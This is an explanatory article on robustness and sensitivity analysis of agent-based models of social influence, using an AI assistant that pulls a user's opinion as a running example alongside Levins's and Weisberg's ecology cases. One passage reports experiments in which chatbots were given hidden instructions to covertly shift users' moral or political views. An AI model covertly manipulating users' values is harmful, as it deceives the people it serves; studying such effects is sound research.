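# Robustness and sensitivity analysis of agent-based models of social influence

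## What do models of social influence assume, and why does it matter?

A model of social influence describes, in formulas or computer code, how people change their opinions when they encounter other people's opinions. Psychologists, sociologists and mathematicians have built such models since the 1950s, mainly to find out why some groups reach agreement while others split into camps. In the last few years, some researchers have added AI assistants that learn what their users value and, through daily use, influence those values.

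Most of these models are agent-based. An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individual agents follow stated rules and the population's behaviour results from their interactions. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) explains that this approach represents every individual and every interaction separately, whereas other kinds of model use an average or one typical person. The modeller programs what one person does after hearing another, rather than programming a population-level outcome such as polarization, then has the computer repeat this many thousands of times and examines the resulting population.

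In the simplest case, an agent's opinion is one number between 0 and 1. If the question is whether to raise a tax, 0 could stand for complete opposition, 0.5 for indifference and 1 for complete support. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) list many other formats, from a plain yes or no to the 11-point scales of social surveys, and point out that researchers often formalize personal values and social norms in much the same way as opinions. A network determines who can influence whom. The modeller also decides whether agents meet in pairs or hear all their contacts at once. The updating rule is the formula by which an agent changes its opinion after encountering another opinion.

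The model's output is a distribution of opinions across the population. It can show consensus, where everyone ends with the same opinion; clustering, where several groups form that agree internally but differ from one another; or polarization, where two groups move towards opposite ends of the scale. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations that produced all three patterns in a population where everyone can influence everyone else. Each run started with opinions scattered at random over the whole scale, and the runs differed mainly in the rule for updating opinions.

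### Four updating rules

The oldest rule is repeated averaging. The psychologist John French proposed it in 1956, and it now usually carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published his version in 1974. At each step every agent moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and the opinions of its contacts:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of agent i at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to the opinion of j. Each agent's weights add up to 1. If the network is connected, so that everyone influences everyone else at least through intermediaries, the population ends in consensus. (There are odd exceptions: two people who each adopt the other's opinion outright will swap views forever.)

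This result was awkward because real communities do not agree on everything. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a community that splits into two camps. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) treats this question as a fundamental problem of the field. Much of the later work has been an attempt to answer it.

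Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen kept the averaging but tied every agent to its first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − sᵢ) xᵢ(0)

The number sᵢ is the agent's susceptibility to influence. At sᵢ = 1 the formula reduces to DeGroot's, and at sᵢ = 0 the agent's opinion never changes. At values in between, the agent is influenced at every step by both other agents' opinions and its own initial opinion. Populations under this rule usually settle into lasting disagreement, though it is narrower than at the start. Flache and colleagues stress that no agent can ever leave the range of the initial opinions.

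Bounded confidence is the assumption that people ignore opinions further from their own than a set distance, written ε. Guillaume Deffuant and his co-authors let agents meet in random pairs:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)) if |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε, and xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) otherwise

The number μ sets how far the agent moves in one meeting. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version, agents don't meet in pairs, and each moves straight to the plain average of all opinions within ε of its own. When everyone has the same ε, pairwise meetings preserve the population's average opinion, while Hegselmann and Krause's version can shift it. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) shows that, under the same condition, both versions come to rest in the same kind of state, where any two opinions are either identical or more than ε apart. A small ε therefore leaves many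 clusters and a large one leaves a single cluster. The usual psychological motivation for the cut-off is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Experiments can test whether people really have such a cut-off.

Under all of these rules people either approach each other or stay put. Repulsion models add movement away from distant views. Flache and colleagues give a simple version, in which the step size changes sign with distance:

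xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ (1 − 2|xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)|) (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

The bracket is positive when two opinions are less than 0.5 apart, so the agent moves closer, and negative when they are further apart, so the agent moves away. If opinions start out random, two camps form at the ends of the scale. Extremists push away moderates on the other side of the scale, and those moderates pull their like-minded contacts along. The formula doesn't keep opinions between 0 and 1, so the programmer has to add a line of code that cuts them off at those limits.

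### One person and one AI

Suppose a person with susceptibility s = 0.1 starts at 0.2 and talks regularly to an AI system whose position is always 0.8. Under repeated averaging, each update gives the AI's position a weight of 0.1 and the person's current opinion a weight of 0.9. Under bounded confidence and repulsion, s replaces μ.

With repeated averaging, the gap between the person and the AI shrinks by a tenth at every step. The gap starts at 0.6, so after t steps the person is at 0.8 − 0.6 · 0.9ᵗ. The person passes the halfway mark at step 7, comes within 0.01 of the AI at step 39, and converges to 0.8.

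The anchored rule gives x = s · 0.8 + (1 − s) · 0.2 = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. The inputs are the same at every later step, so the person stays at 0.26.

Under bounded confidence with ε = 0.3, the AI is too far away (0.6) to influence the person, who stays at 0.2.

With repulsion the first step size is 0.1 · (1 − 1.2) = −0.02, and the person moves from 0.2 to 0.188. The distance has now grown, so the next push is a little stronger, and so on. The person reaches 0 at the ninth step. (A cruder rule, in which the person simply retreats by s times the distance, gets there in four.)

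| Updating rule | After 1 step | After 10 steps | In the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated averaging | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Averaging with an anchor | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Bounded confidence, ε = 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Repulsion | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The person, the AI and the value of s are the same in every row, yet the outcomes range from complete conversion to a shift to the opposite extreme. Repeated averaging and the anchored rule give the same result after one exchange, as the first-step column shows, so an experiment that measured opinions straight after a single conversation could not distinguish them, however large its sample.

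### Artifacts, and three questions to ask of a result

A researcher who computed only the first row of that table might conclude that a persistent AI eventually converts its users. This conclusion follows from the model, but it may still be an artifact, which is a result that an unrealistic or arbitrary assumption produces and that disappears when another reasonable assumption replaces it.

Galán and colleagues divide every model's assumptions into core ones, which the modeller cares about, and accessory ones, which are there because the program will not run without them. An artifact arises when an accessory assumption causes the interesting result but the modeller believes that the assumption makes no difference. Their example is a simulation on a grid of square cells, where the finding vanishes if the cells are hexagons. They distinguish artifacts from errors, in which the code does something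 other than what its author intended, such as a loop that skips half the agents. Careful checking of the code (verification) can find an error like this but not an artifact, because a program with an artifact can still do exactly what its author wanted.

In the repulsion row, the updating rule moves the person's opinion away from the AI's, but the opinion stops at 0 only because a line of code cuts opinions off at the end of the scale. Without that line, the opinion would keep falling without limit, so a report that users "settle at the extreme" would describe an artifact of the code.

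It is harder to tell whether the conversion result is an artifact, because that depends on which replacements are reasonable. If there were strong evidence that people average with no anchor and no cut-off, the other three rows would no longer be strong objections. So it helps to ask about robustness, sensitivity and validation separately.

A result is robust if it still holds when the model's assumptions change. The conclusion that the user ends at the AI's position is not robust here, because it fails under three of the four rules. The weaker conclusion that the user never goes beyond the AI's position holds under all four, but it is much less interesting. This trade-off between strength and robustness is common.

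Sensitivity is how much each input of a given model affects its output. If susceptibility, s, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the person still ends at 0.8 under repeated averaging, only sooner. Under the anchored rule, the end point is 0.2 + 0.6s, so it rises from 0.26 to 0.5. Under bounded confidence, s makes no difference while ε is below 0.6, and once ε reaches 0.6 the person moves to 0.8. The repulsion model also changes abruptly, but at a different point: an AI at 0.69 draws the person up to 0.69, while an AI at 0.71 drives the same person down to 0. A researcher who varied s only within the averaging model would report that susceptibility has no effect on where people end up, which is false under the anchored rule, so varying a model's numbers cannot replace varying its rule.

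Researchers calibrate a model by choosing parameter values that make it fit data, and validate it by testing its predictions against data they did not use for calibration. (Galán and colleagues use "validation" more broadly, for any assessment of how useful a model is for its purpose.) Flache and colleagues note that researchers can, in principle, check an agent-based model at two levels, by comparing its updating rule with how individuals behave and its simulated population with a real one. They found far more theoretical models than empirical tests, and warned that even small, seemingly innocent changes in the assumptions can profoundly alter the predictions.

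A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. Four models may agree because they share a mistake. A model may also fit the data for the wrong reason, and Starnini and colleagues show how easily this happens with individual opinion changes. Suppose a person at −0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1 hears a message at −0.2 and moves to −0.7. They may have rejected the message and moved away from it, or they may have accepted it as another argument for the negative side and moved further in that direction, which is called directional updating. Both mechanisms produce the same observed change.

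### Claims about AI and human values

Forecasts about AI and values cover years or decades, but nobody has opinion data over that length of time for people who use AI assistants. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) surveys controlled studies of people interacting with chatbots, and its examples last between three and twelve weeks. Companies hold most of the longer records of everyday use, which outside researchers cannot access. Researchers therefore use simulations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how personal assistants might lock in their users' values, but cautions that simulation cannot replace studies of real adoption.

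One of the short studies, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), provides mild evidence against a strong anchor. In it, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift their judgment. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. The anchored rule would not produce such a lasting shift, because a person who has moved from 0.2 to 0.26 and hears nothing more from the AI falls back to 0.206 at the next step. But the sample was small and young, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway (the team reports that its control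 analyses exclude this explanation). Nobody knows how many days one step of a model corresponds to, and the team acknowledges that the effects over months or years are still unknown.

A larger experiment found much less movement from hidden persuasion. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

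The 1-point shift is reassuring over eight weeks, but the longer-term effect depends on how people update their opinions. If they average opinions without staying anchored to their first one, even a pull that weak adds up for as long as they keep using the chatbot, and the shift after ten years could be large. If they stay anchored to their first opinion, the shift may already be close to its maximum. The eight-week result is consistent with either rule.

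## What does it mean for a model's conclusion to be robust?

The practice of checking a result against several models took shape in population biology, as a way to tell whether the result came from the biology in a model or from the model's simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that a faithful model of interacting species would need perhaps 100 linked equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers could not solve such a system, and he thought the solution would mean nothing to anyone anyway, so biologists simplify.

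Levins wrote that everybody knows which features of a map to trust. Places that are next to each other on paper are next to each other in reality, but the colours are arbitrary, and a microscope would show only paper fibres. It is much less obvious which features of a mathematical model are, like the fibres, unrelated to what it represents.

Levins's remedy was to treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* connects the phrase with old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers to look for the points on which the papers' separate lies agreed. It adds that Levins did not intend the method to guarantee truth.

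### A robust result and a fragile one

Levins's example of a robust result is that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. One of his models has two habitats, and an organism does worse the more its habitat differs from its ideal. Another has a continuous range of environments, over which a species spreads a fixed amount of fitness. Both models produce broad niches where conditions vary over time. But in both, Levins looked only for the population that would do best, and neither model includes genetics. He therefore added a model of one gene with two variants, in which inheritance limits the populations that can exist. Niches still broaden in this model once the environment varies enough.

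His fragile example is the claim that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. According to Levins, it follows from the standard equation for growth towards a limit,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the number that the environment can support. It also follows from a model of many predators and prey that has no K at all. This looks like agreement between two very different models. In both, however, a high r speeds up the crash of an oversized population as well as the growth of a small one, and nobody intended r to describe crashes.

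A small addition to the model can also reverse the result. If outside predators remove a share p of the population, it settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.2, a species with r = 0.5 settles at 600 and one with r = 1 at 800, so the faster breeder now has the larger population. Two models that agree because they share a questionable feature provide little more evidence than one.

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea beyond models in 1981. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) report in *Robustness analysis* that he defined something as robust if it stays the same under several, at least partly independent, ways of arriving at it. Those ways may be models, instruments or senses. For example, people trust that a table is there partly because they see and feel its edges in the same place.

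Robustness is appealing because several derivations of the same conclusion are less likely to all be wrong than a single one. If a derivation has ten steps and each has a 5% chance of error, it has a 40% chance of containing a mistake. Two unrelated derivations both go wrong only 16% of the time, and three only 6%. But these figures hold only if the errors are independent. If all three derivations start from the same false premise, they fail together, and the result has what Wimsatt called illusory robustness. Philosophers still dispute whether models can be independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence.

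### The Volterra principle, step by step

In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) turned Levins's advice into a procedure and illustrated it with the Volterra principle, a surprising result from ecology. According to this principle, a poison that kills both a pest and its predators can increase the pest's numbers.

The simplest model describes V prey and P predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

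Here r is the prey's growth rate without predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, b is the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. Predator numbers hold steady when births equal deaths, baV = m, which gives V = m/(ab). Prey numbers hold steady when growth equals losses, r = aP, which gives P = r/a. Both populations rise and fall in endless cycles, and these two values are their averages over time.

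A general poison lowers r and raises m, so the average number of prey, m/(ab), rises and the average number of predators, r/a, falls. Predators that die sooner need more prey to replace themselves, and prey that multiply more slowly support fewer predators. For example, if r = 1, a = 0.01, b = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the averages are 500 prey and 100 predators. A poison that lowers r by 0.2 and raises m by 0.2 changes the averages to 700 prey and 80 predators.

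This could still be an artifact of a very simple model. Weisberg's procedure starts by looking for a result that several different models share. He first adds crowding, by replacing rV with r(1 − V/K)V, so that prey growth slows as the population approaches K. Then he adds satiation. However many prey there are, a predator can catch no more than c of them per unit of time, and its catch changes from aV to c(1 − e^(−aV/c)). With K = 2,000, c = 20 and the other numbers as before, the same poison has these effects:

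| Model | Prey, before and after poison | Predators, before and after poison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 500 → 700 | 100 → 80 |
| With crowding | 500 → 700 | 75 → 52 |
| With crowding and satiation | 575 → 862 | 82 → 56 |

Other features of the basic model are not robust. Its regular cycles, whose size depends only on the starting numbers, disappear as soon as the equations include crowding.

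The next step is to find the common structure that produces the shared result. In each model, the abundance of prey depends mostly on the death rate of the predators, and the abundance of predators depends mostly on the growth rate of the prey. Weisberg links this structure to the result in a conditional statement, his version of a robust theorem: other things being equal, if the two abundances depend on each other's rates in this way, a general poison will increase the prey and reduce the predators.

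Up to this point the theorem is only mathematics. Someone has to interpret it, by deciding what in a real field or sea corresponds to r, m and the rest. (Weisberg counts this interpretation as a step of its own.)

Finally, the modeller looks for conditions under which the theorem fails. In the basic model, for example, a poison that lowers r by more than 1 makes prey growth negative, so the prey die out and the predators starve. Weisberg suggests that enough work of this kind might eventually replace the phrase "other things being equal" with a specific list of exceptions. Even then, one could not use the theorem to predict what will happen in a particular orchard without knowing that the common structure is present there and that nothing else interferes.

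The procedure also works on the example of one person and one AI, where none of the four updating rules moves the person past the AI's position. The rules' common structure is that no single meeting moves the person past the AI, although it may push them away from the AI. The robust theorem would be that no series of such meetings moves the person past the AI either, which is close to a truism.

Searching for exceptions is more informative. Suppose a person updates directionally, meaning they count each message as another argument for its side. They start at 0.6, hear repeatedly from an AI at 0.7, and move up by 0.02 each time. After the sixth message they are at 0.72, past the AI's position. Anyone relying on the theorem therefore needs evidence about whether people update directionally.

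### Changing numbers, mechanisms and the type of model

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguished three kinds of robustness and reported that the Volterra principle has all three. A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the model's parameter values change. In the basic predator model, algebra shows this, because m/(ab) rises with m for any positive a and b. A result has structural robustness if it still holds when the model's mechanisms change, such as when crowding or satiation is added. It has representational robustness if it still holds in a different type of model. Weisberg and Reisman tested this by replacing equations for whole populations with individual-based models (ecologists' term for agent-based models).

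That last test is weaker evidence than it seems. Houkes and Vaesen point out in *Robust!* that in one of the individual-based models, one or both species went extinct at every parameter setting. Weisberg and Reisman had a reason to set that model aside, since a poison can't shift the balance between two species when one is extinct. But they kept looking for a model that would reproduce the principle, and found one after adding a limit on how many animals the environment could support. Houkes and Vaesen conclude that the principle served as a design specification for the simulation. If the simulation had not reproduced it, ecologists would have doubted the simulation and kept the principle. *The Volterra Principle Generalized (2022)* raises a different doubt, arguing that the predator-prey models amount to one general model rather than several independent ones.

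The same three kinds of test apply to models of people. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, members of two groups live on a checkerboard and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. As Houkes and colleagues describe, the groups end up in separate neighbourhoods even if everyone would be content with a third of their neighbours belonging to their own group. Changing the size of the board or the population tests parameter robustness.

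A stronger test changes the agents' preferences. *Robustness analysis and tractability in modeling* (Lisciandra, 2016) cites work in which segregation appeared even though individuals preferred to be in the minority. It also mentions versions that replace the simulation with mathematical analysis, which tests representational robustness. In an opinion model, varying ε would be a parameter test, and replacing bounded confidence with repulsion would be a structural test. A representational test could replace the individual agents with an equation for the share of the population at each opinion.

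The components of Schelling's model are unusually easy to separate. Lisciandra compares them to Lego bricks, which can be removed one at a time, but warns that many models have assumptions that often depend on one another because the mathematics would otherwise be unmanageable. A modeller who replaces one assumption then has to alter others, and if the result changes, it is hard to tell which alteration was responsible.

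Lisciandra also separates robustness analysis from de-idealization, which replaces an unrealistic assumption with a more realistic one. Robustness analysis checks whether alternative models agree when none is more realistic than the others. In de-idealization, the more realistic model becomes the standard, so if the two disagree, the simpler one was wrong. Adding crowding to the predator model is de-idealization by this criterion, because real prey cannot multiply without limit.

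Comparing repeated averaging with the anchored rule is robustness analysis while nobody knows which rule is more realistic. Once somebody knows, the comparison becomes de-idealization.

### Other things called robustness

Parameter, structural and representational robustness are all forms of derivational robustness, meaning that the conclusion can still be derived when the model's assumptions change. In *Some varieties of robustness*, Woodward (2006) warns that scientists also use the word "robust" for other properties, including inferential, measurement and causal robustness. Scientists who do not keep these properties apart may defend one with arguments that support only another.

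Suppose researchers want to know whether conversations with a chatbot make people's moral judgments more lenient. Their finding has inferential robustness if they draw the same conclusion from the same data under different statistical assumptions, for instance with and without an adjustment for age. It has measurement robustness if different instruments give the same result, such as a rating scale and a record of how people treat someone who has broken a rule. The relationship has causal robustness if it still holds after an intervention or a change in circumstances, such as another chatbot or another country. Derivational robustness would mean that models with different updating rules all produce more lenient judgments.

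Agreement between instruments is persuasive because each one responds to the people it measures. If a rating scale and observed behaviour have different weaknesses and both show a shift, people most likely did shift. A simulation doesn't measure people while it runs. When four updating rules lead to the same outcome, the cause may be a fact about people, but it may equally be an assumption built into all four, such as that an opinion is a single number.

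The other kinds of robustness do not guarantee one another either. Twenty statistical specifications may produce the same estimate from a three-week study of an effect that disappears in the fourth week. A conclusion that holds under every updating rule may fail in practice because a company redesigns its assistant or users stop trusting it.

Specialists disagree about how to classify some cases of robustness. Lisciandra notes that many authors cite agreement between climate models as an example of derivational robustness, whereas Woodward treats it as inferential robustness.

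### Finding the assumption that does the work

Robustness analysis is useful even to someone who does not treat agreement between models as evidence. In a reply to critics that Weisberg quotes, Levins later described its purpose as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing" while still understanding a system. Houkes and Vaesen call one such use explorative, meaning that the modeller varies the assumptions to see which lead to which behaviour and makes no claim yet about the world.

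In this role, failing to reproduce a result can be more informative than succeeding. Houkes and colleagues give an example from simulations of scientific communities. Kevin Zollman had found that scientists may identify the better of two theories more reliably if they communicate less, and several simulations of another type supported his results. AnneMarie Borg and her co-authors simulated scientists exchanging arguments and could not reproduce his results. They traced the failure to assumptions in their own model that the earlier models lacked, which helped to specify the kind of research to which Zollman's finding applies.

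Exploration can also rule out an explanation of a model's behaviour. The Volterra principle still holds when crowding is added to the basic model, so it does not depend on the assumption that prey can multiply without limit.

The AI's complete conversion of its user under repeated averaging is open to the same treatment. A mixed rule connects repeated averaging with the anchored rule by replacing a share k of the person's current opinion with their first one:

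x(t+1) = s · 0.8 + (1 − s) · [(1 − k) · x(t) + k · 0.2]

At k = 0 this is repeated averaging, and at k = 1 it is the anchored rule. With s = 0.1, the person ends at (0.08 + 0.18k) / (0.1 + 0.9k), which is 0.80 for k = 0, 0.75 for k = 0.01, 0.52 for k = 0.1 and 0.26 for k = 1.

Complete conversion therefore requires that the first opinion have no weight at all, and a weight of one tenth cuts the eventual shift almost in half. The calculation shows that an experiment would have to measure whether a person's first opinion keeps even a slight influence after many conversations. It is not evidence about how real people behave.

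## Is agreement between unrealistic models evidence?

Besides using robustness to explore their models, many modellers treat agreement between several models as a reason to believe that the shared result holds in the real world. Philosophers of science have argued since the early 1990s about whether this is justified when all the models are unrealistic.

Suppose two people with susceptibility 0.1 start at 0.2 and 0.6, and both talk regularly to an AI system whose position is always 0.8. Under repeated averaging, both end at 0.8, so the gap between them falls from 0.4 to zero. Under the anchored rule, they end at 0.26 and 0.62, a gap of 0.36. Under the mixed rule with k = 0.1, they end at 0.52 and 0.71, a gap of 0.19. In all three models, sharing an AI brings its users closer together. Should the models' agreement persuade someone who doubts all three rules?

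### The objection that models can share an error

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized Levins's method in 1993. They argued that if we knew one of the models was true, we could trust any result that all the models implied. But if all the models are false, they may agree because they share an error.

Orzack and Sober also objected that Levins had not defined "independent". *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) reviews the definitions they considered. If models were statistically independent, knowing the result of one would not help you predict the result of another. Levins's models can't meet this condition, because he required them to share a biological assumption. If that assumption produces the result in one model, it will probably do so in the next. If models were logically independent, the truth of one would not imply that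 another was true or false. Models with conflicting assumptions can't meet this condition either. If one model has animals mating at random and another has them preferring similar mates, at most one can be true.

A robustness analysis also doesn't involve collecting new data. For example, an ecologist can derive the Volterra principle from a second set of equations without observing any more animals.

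Weisberg accepted part of this. In his view, robustness analysis only identifies a robust theorem, and the theorem's support comes from low-level confirmation, his term for the evidence that already justifies building models of a certain kind. Ecologists, for instance, have good reason to think that equations can describe how populations grow and shrink. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, objects that the notion of low-level confirmation is not clear enough.

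Even if it were clear, modellers of opinion could not rely on it as much as ecologists can. Flache and colleagues found few empirical tests of social influence models, so there is much less evidence that an opinion behaves like a number that moves by weighted averaging. Weisberg's reply therefore supports the Volterra principle more strongly than it supports the three AI models.

### Separating the mechanism from the mathematics

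The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni offered a more ambitious defence in 2010. They separate a model's substantive assumptions, which describe the causal mechanism under study, from its tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. (Galán and colleagues draw a similar distinction between core and accessory assumptions.) If a result still follows after the modeller replaces one tractability assumption with another, it probably doesn't depend on either, which makes it more credible that the mechanism is responsible.

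Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Robustness Analysis Disclaimer* (2012), use the example of economic models of why firms and workers gather in a few regions. In some of these models, transport costs rise linearly with distance. In others, costs take an "iceberg" form, in which a fraction of the goods melts away on the journey. Firms cluster in both versions when economies of scale are high, market power is strong and transport is cheap. They point out that both versions share the realistic assumption that transport costs more over longer distances. In their view, only the false parts, the linear costs and the melting, need to be independent, meaning that nobody has a prior reason to expect both to distort the result in the same way.

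The two kinds of assumption are harder to separate in a model of opinion. The anchor in the anchored rule may be a serious claim about psychology or a convenient way to stop a simulated population from reaching consensus.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in *Buyer beware* (2011) that philosophers had greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, and that it helps scientists discover hypotheses rather than confirm them. One of their arguments was that some false assumptions always remain. For example, the ecologist Henry Horn modelled how the mix of trees in a forest changes, and tested the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but not the model's other false assumptions. As long as any of these remain, they argued, the model cannot specify what causes what.

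Kuorikoski and colleagues answered that no model could meet this standard, because every model contains simplifications. By that standard, a model of gravitation with a slightly wrong gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They think confidence comes in degrees, and agree that testing one assumption among many, as Horn did, justifies very little. This is a good answer to the claim that a single false assumption ruins a model, but it doesn't establish how much confidence a partly tested model deserves.

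Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also argued that models are rarely independent, because modellers select assumptions that deliver the result they want and everyone in a discipline builds from the same toolkit. Kuorikoski and colleagues replied that researchers also have an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile, so a community will test assumptions that its individual members would not. They admitted that they had no data on whether this happens often enough. They partly shared the worry about the toolkit, and wrote that robustness analysis will not help if a field never questions some of its assumptions.

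Odenbaugh later put the problem as a dilemma in *Robustness Redux*. When a modeller replaces a doubtful assumption, the new one is either true or another simplification. If it is true, the modeller should use it and does not need robustness analysis. If it is another simplification, the doubt remains.

Gareth Fuller and Armin Schulz respond in *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) that a modeller can sometimes deal with a whole group of simplifications together, if the group covers every possibility. The weight k in the mixed rule is an example. It has to lie between 0 and 1, and the gap between the two users always ends at

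k(1 − s) / (s + k(1 − s))

times its original size. This fraction is below 1 whenever s is above 0. So if people follow some version of the mixed rule, nobody needs to know their value of k to conclude that the gap narrows. But k is a single number with known limits, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways in which people might update their opinions.

### How much independence is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives a sense of how much depends on independence. Suppose the claim that sharing an AI brings its users closer together starts with a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that a model gives this result with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Then

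odds after the result = odds before the result × (0.9 / 0.3)

Each independent model triples the odds. They are 3 to 1 after one model (a probability of 0.75), 9 to 1 after two (0.90), and 27 to 1 after three (0.96).

Now suppose all three models share the assumption that decides the outcome. Once the first model has given the result, the other two are certain to give it too, whether or not the claim is true. Their results multiply the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 0.75.

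A modeller usually won't know which of these situations applies. The last column of the table is based on a 10% chance that the models share the decisive assumption and a 90% chance that they are independent.

| Number of agreeing models | Independent | Sharing the decisive assumption | 10% chance of sharing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
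| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

In the last column, twenty agreeing models provide less support than five. Even if the claim is true, each independent model has a one in ten chance of missing the result, so twenty of them would all give it only 12% of the time. Models that share the decisive assumption would all give it 90% of the time. Perfect agreement among twenty models is therefore a sign that they are not independent.

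### Why models are not like bathroom scales

Harris points out that instruments, unlike models, respond to what they measure. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person's weight explains the agreement. But the averaging formula would imply that an AI brings its users closer together even if AI drove people apart. So the critics want a further argument that the models represent people well enough, because without one, the truth of the claim cannot explain why the models agree.

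Harris also argues that the independence condition in the 2010 defence is unreasonable. The condition requires that, if you already know the result holds in the world, learning that one model reproduces it should not change how strongly you expect the next model to do so. Scales meet this condition, because if you know that you weigh 200 pounds, a correct reading on one scale doesn't change what you expect from another. But suppose you know that a poison increased the number of pests and don't know why. If one predator-prey model reproduces the increase, you will expect a second model with the same mechanism to reproduce it too.

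She then considers a weaker condition, under which the person already knows that the mechanism produces the result in the real world. The person then learns nothing new from the shared mechanism, but most models also share some tractability assumptions, which can make them agree. Independence can also fail in the opposite direction. If two models describe the same process with competing formulas, at most one of which is adequate, the success of one may be a reason to expect the other to fail.

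The mathematics that Kuorikoski and colleagues relied on also assumes that unreliable sources give random answers. Broken scales from different factories might do this, but unreliable models may all err in the same direction.

A later reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, concedes Harris's point about the 2010 condition but argues that robustness can raise confidence without it. If a second derivation makes people expect more from the shared mechanism, as Harris says it does, it has strengthened the link between that mechanism and the result. A small increase in confidence requires only that some false assumption that might have produced the result turns out to be unnecessary, while high confidence requires every assumption in the family of models to be either true or unnecessary.

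By this standard, the three AI models justify a small increase in confidence. They show that the gap narrows regardless of how much weight people give to their first opinion, but they don't test the assumptions that all three share.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach agrees that independence is the wrong requirement, and proposes that a new model adds support if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. His main illustration comes from experiments. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that the unusual shape of that pollen was responsible. Pollen from other plants also moved, which ruled this out. Powdered minerals moved too, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were very similar, but each was useful because, under a particular rival explanation, the movement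 should have stopped, and it didn't. The explanation that survived was that molecules in the liquid were pushing the particles around.

Similarly, the Volterra principle still holds in a predator-prey model in which prey can hide, so it does not depend on the original model's assumption that prey have no cover.

In the Bayesian example, three models that share a decisive assumption leave the probability at 0.75, and a fourth with the same assumption would not change it. If the fourth model instead drops that assumption, is otherwise independent, and still gives the result, the odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1 and the probability rises to 0.90.

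Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it works for many models. Moving molecules can explain what Brown saw. When several models agree, the explanation has to be that their result is true and that all of them are adequate for detecting it, and not by luck. If the models contradict one another, a modeller who thinks that at most one of them can be adequate cannot explain the agreement this way. A modeller who instead thinks that the differences between the models are irrelevant already expects the same result from each, so there is no rival explanation left to rule out.

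She compares the two cases to a detective questioning people in two rooms. In Room B, everyone has agreed in advance to give the same answer, so questioning a second person is useless. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder, and the others can only guess or lie. Agreement in Room A is still informative, because if exactly one of ten people is an honest witness and all ten name the same suspect, the witness must have named that suspect.

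Repeated averaging and the anchored rule can't both be right about how the same person updates their opinion. Agreement between models that use such competing rules is still some evidence for a result if one of the rules tried is likely to be adequate. Harris cautions that judging this requires some idea of what the adequate models might look like and how well the existing ones cover them. If none of the rules tried is adequate, the agreement is not evidence, however many models agree.

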